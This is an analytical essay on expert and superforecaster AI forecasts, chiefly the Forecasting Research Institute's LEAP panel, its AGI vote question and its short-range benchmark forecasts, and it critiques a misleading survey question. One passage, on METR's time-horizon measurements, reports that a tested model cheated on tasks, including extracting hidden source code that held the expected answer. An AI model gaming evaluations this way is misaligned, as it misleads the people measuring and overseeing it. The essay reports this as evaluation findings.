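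That number overstates the case because it covers three forecasts chosen after the events had happened. It should also account for the forecasts that did not come true. In addition, the 2022 tournament and the panel did not have all the same participants.

Suppose a reader thinks the superforecasters are equally likely to be well calibrated on AI mathematics or too cautious, where "too cautious" means that events they give a 10% chance happen 40% of the time. Each such event that happens multiplies the odds that they are too cautious by four, so the two Millennium results alone would raise those odds to 16 to 1. Each 10% event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, so three or four of them offset one that does. After the two Millennium results, seven other 10% events that didn't happen would bring the reader almost back to even odds.

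Some forecasts have been accurate. The volunteers in AI Digest's 2025 survey predicted the year's best FrontierMath score almost exactly, though partly by luck. Overall, forecasters still seem to have underestimated AI progress in mathematics, since results kept surprising them after they had a chance to adjust.

It is much less clear that they have been too slow on everything else. Panelists with high forecasts pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that its results are easy to verify, which isn't true of most work. Williams suggests that AI may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The HLMI date depends on the slowest tasks, so moving it earlier by as many years as the survey missed on mathematics would mean assuming that AI will learn to nurse a patient or rewire a house as quickly as it learned to prove theorems.

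## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: asking experts repeatedly

The experts who gave a Millennium Prize solution a 10% chance by 2027 belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Each month, the institute sends a set of questions, called a wave, to 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The project will last three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

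### What the panel repairs

The panel's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each wave, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. They also explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy and colleagues report that these explanations average 92 words.

Without the explanations, nobody would know that some panelists were forecasting the award of a Millennium Prize instead of a solution. If a respondent to the AI Impacts survey misread a question in the same way, the organizers would see only the numerical answer.

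Asking the same people again also makes changes of opinion easier to interpret. Sarma and colleagues think it could help separate real changes from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence. Identifying those experts requires scoring their forecasts against outcomes, which the institute can check for most of the panel's questions.

For questions about quantities, panelists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so the institute can compare how unsure each person is with how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation comes from individuals' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. A chart showing only the spread of the experts' medians would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

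The panel is broader than the AI Impacts sample. LEAP's second wave drew answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so more than half of these experts work on economics or policy. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the professions, which were rarely statistically significant, so this mix probably has little effect on the results.

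It is less clear that the panel corrects non-response bias. Its response rate can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 15%, which is a share of everyone invited. The 277 experts who answered the panel's second wave are about 82% of its 339 members, all of whom had already agreed to join. People willing to answer long questionnaires every month for three years may also be less typical of the field than those willing to answer one short survey.

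### AGI by majority vote

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked panelists when AGI would arrive. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this to happen if it did.

To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, so it could qualify even if people were still cheaper in every job. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, which makes it even odder that the panel's AGI date is later than the HLMI date.

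In a footnote to its results, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This bar is much higher in one respect, because a system would have to beat everyone above the 90th percentile, or 10,000 people in a profession of 100,000. If some panelists had this version in mind, their dates are for a harder milestone.

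The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The table multiplies the conditional probabilities by 0.8 to give the overall chance that the vote will have happened by each date.

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

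The experts' overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional median was 2047. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2054.

A vote avoids the problems of Metaculus's lists of tests and, unlike the HLMI definition, specifies who decides whether the milestone has been reached. But panelists have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. An expert who expects a qualifying system in 2040, and thinks the majority will take five years to agree that it qualifies, should answer 2045.

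The panel may also no longer exist when its vote is needed. The project's three years end in 2028, while the experts put half of their conditional probability on dates after 2050. Unless the institute keeps the panel going for decades, nobody will hold the vote needed to score most of these AGI forecasts. Panelists probably understood the vote as a stand-in for informed opinion, which is reasonable.

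### What changed in nine months

In Wave 8, the institute repeated a question from an earlier wave for the first time. It asked experts how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Silver puts credit cards at Level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10. Because the repeated question wasn't about AGI dates, the panel can't yet show whether any expert's forecast of when AGI will arrive has changed.

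The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters. Among the public, it rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The increases are small, but a change in who was answering can't explain them, though it might explain shifts on Metaculus. The passage of time can't explain them either, because the deadline stayed at 2040. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed about half the gap between the two groups. The institute's 2022 tournament had found superforecasters more doubtful about AI than experts, so they seem to be raising low expectations in response to events.

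About a quarter of participants changed their answers substantially, although the average rose only slightly. While about 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. A survey of two separate samples would have shown the rise in the average but not these individual changes.

Some of those large changes are probably noise. The levels are vague, and few people will remember nine months later how they distinguished a technology of the century from a technology of the millennium. With only two answers from each person, we can't tell who learned something and who would give a different answer every time. A third round would help, because random changes would tend to reverse.

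### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The panel's short-range forecasts provide the first evidence of its accuracy. One set concerns METR's "time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long human experts take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

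When Wave 8 opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public expected 3. On May 8, less than three weeks after the wave opened and three days before it closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase was already most of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

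The experts seem to have extended an old trend. Their forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports almost the same pace for 2019 through 2025, with horizons doubling "a little less than twice a year". More recent growth has been faster, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

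People who know the measure well have made the same mistake. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the 50% horizon would grow from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative". But the 95% confidence interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looked.

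The panel's longer forecasts for the same measure are odd. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach eight hours in the fall of 2027. If it took until the end of 2030, it would be doubling only about once every 39 months.

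Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or thought METR would run out of hard tasks. But they may not have compared their two answers. The levels they predicted for given years didn't fit with the years they predicted for given levels, even though they spent about three times as long on the questionnaire as respondents to the AI Impacts survey, where the form of the question also changed the dates.

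The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is very probably too low, but the question may be hard to resolve officially. In August, METR's page still listed no measurement newer than the one from May. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. For example, in one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

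On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The same model can have a different horizon on a different set of tasks, so the institute may have to choose which version of the test to use to resolve its question.

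Choices like this can matter more than the gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours. METR normally treats the average time of successful human attempts as a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applies to the May figure, it becomes roughly 4 to 4.6 hours, which is above all three groups' medians. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a question about growth would have been a more reliable test of the panelists than a question about the time horizon on one date.

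The other result concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made of programming contest problems. In the paper that introduced it, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, without external tools. In Wave 4, in November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

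After the wave closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve to at least that figure. AI thus reached the experts' forecast for 2030 about five years early. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had expected at least 60% by 2030.

The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. A reader commented on the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three.

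A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in 20. The record is also the best score among many models, which makes it more likely that at least one had a lucky run. Luck may therefore explain part of the result, but a good forecast of a record should have allowed for that.

Both results suggest that the experts underestimated the speed of AI progress, as they had in 2022, but results that arrive before the deadline are biased toward that conclusion, as they were on Metaculus. A fair test will be possible in 2027, when the institute can score all the panel's forecasts for 2026 together.

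The institute hopes to find out which panelists were most accurate on questions like these and what else those panelists believe. This is an advantage over the AI Impacts survey, but it may not help much in judging forecasts about AGI. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI early forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it late.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

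The panel's most quoted early result turned out to be misleading. In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, and a 28% chance for the "slow" one.

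The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

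A forum writer called titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and imagines a panel of 57 people. If progress is rapid, she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid". If it isn't, she still expects 13 to choose it, because some people are easily impressed.

The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. titotal puts this average at 20 people, or 35% of the panel. The exact figure is slightly higher, at 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 people, or 37%. Either way, an expert who believed the probability was 23% and gave her best answer would report a much higher number.

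In general, if *p* is her probability of rapid progress, *r* is the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and *w* is the share she expects to choose it when progress isn't, her best answer is

*s* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

Solving for *p* gives the belief behind a given answer, *p* = (*s* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*). The table shows this formula applied to an answer of 23%.

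| Expected "rapid" votes if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" votes if it isn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | Below 1% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The original report would have been right only in the first row, which requires a panel that is unanimous and never wrong. Under titotal's own assumptions, someone who answered 23% would have thought rapid progress almost impossible. The error can also go the other way if panelists are reluctant to call anything rapid, as in the last row.

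All of this assumes that people answered the question as written, and many probably didn't. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can now tell which question people were answering, which seems right. The 23% might be close to what the experts believe, but only because some of them didn't follow the instructions.

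The institute changed its wording by December 2, 2025, about three weeks after publication. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy of the institute discussed the problem with titotal and checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared.

They defended the question's design, however. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute a result to score forecasts against. The institute also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob can still give a useful forecast of how his colleagues will vote, and the institute can reward him if he is right.

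titotal replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects an accurate panel and gives rapid progress a 50% chance could answer 50%. So could someone who thinks the panelists will vote at random. titotal would ask people for their own probabilities first, then for the chance that each scenario will get the most votes, and perhaps for the share of the panel that would recognize rapid progress if it happened. The institute could score the second and third answers, and readers would get the first, which is the one they want.

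Karger also said the error had no large effect on the report's results, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the affected question was the one people were most likely to quote.

The AGI question in Wave 8 is better designed, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree instead of the size of the vote. Doubts about the panel still affect the answer, but less. Someone who is 87.5% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not it does, should answer 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 80%, which was also the median expert's answer.

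### Three futures to choose from

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Panelists had to divide 100% among three scenarios, and even the "slow" one included a good deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and can make a song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard worried that calling this "slow" would anchor people, making them treat it as the least that could happen and judge everything else from there.

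One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and that panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this. Some respondents even thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that the report should have included "best matching" whenever it gave the results.

Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. That already looks far too low for software and mathematics. In early 2026, METR estimated that AI had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 12 hours. Those tasks are longer than the scenario's eight-hour jobs, though tidier than freelance work. In the scenario, AI also rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, which is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes proof. Robots better support Bouchard's forecast, which noted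 that Metaculus's median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032.

This unevenness creates a problem for the 2030 vote. If AI is proving famous conjectures by then but can't empty a dishwasher, panelists could agree on every fact and still reasonably choose different scenarios. The result would depend on how much weight each panelist gave to mathematics and housework.

Anchoring is possible even if the slow scenario was a sensible minimum. The experts gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. People might split any three options labeled low, middle and high in roughly this way. This is only suggestive, since careful thought could lead to the same split. A proper test would give a random half of the panel a slow scenario with almost no progress. If those panelists still gave it about 28%, the labels would be strongly influencing their answers.

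The institute has good reason to run such a test. Bouchard points to a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The report's author considered this a problem specific to very small probabilities, but said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and that the institute will publish the results.

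The institute still uses scenarios of slow and rapid progress, but no longer makes panelists guess how their colleagues would vote. In the wave that ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, it asked them what would follow if each scenario came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts the median expert forecast of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 at 1.65 million after slow AI progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. These numbers still depend on panelists picturing the same thing when they read "rapid".
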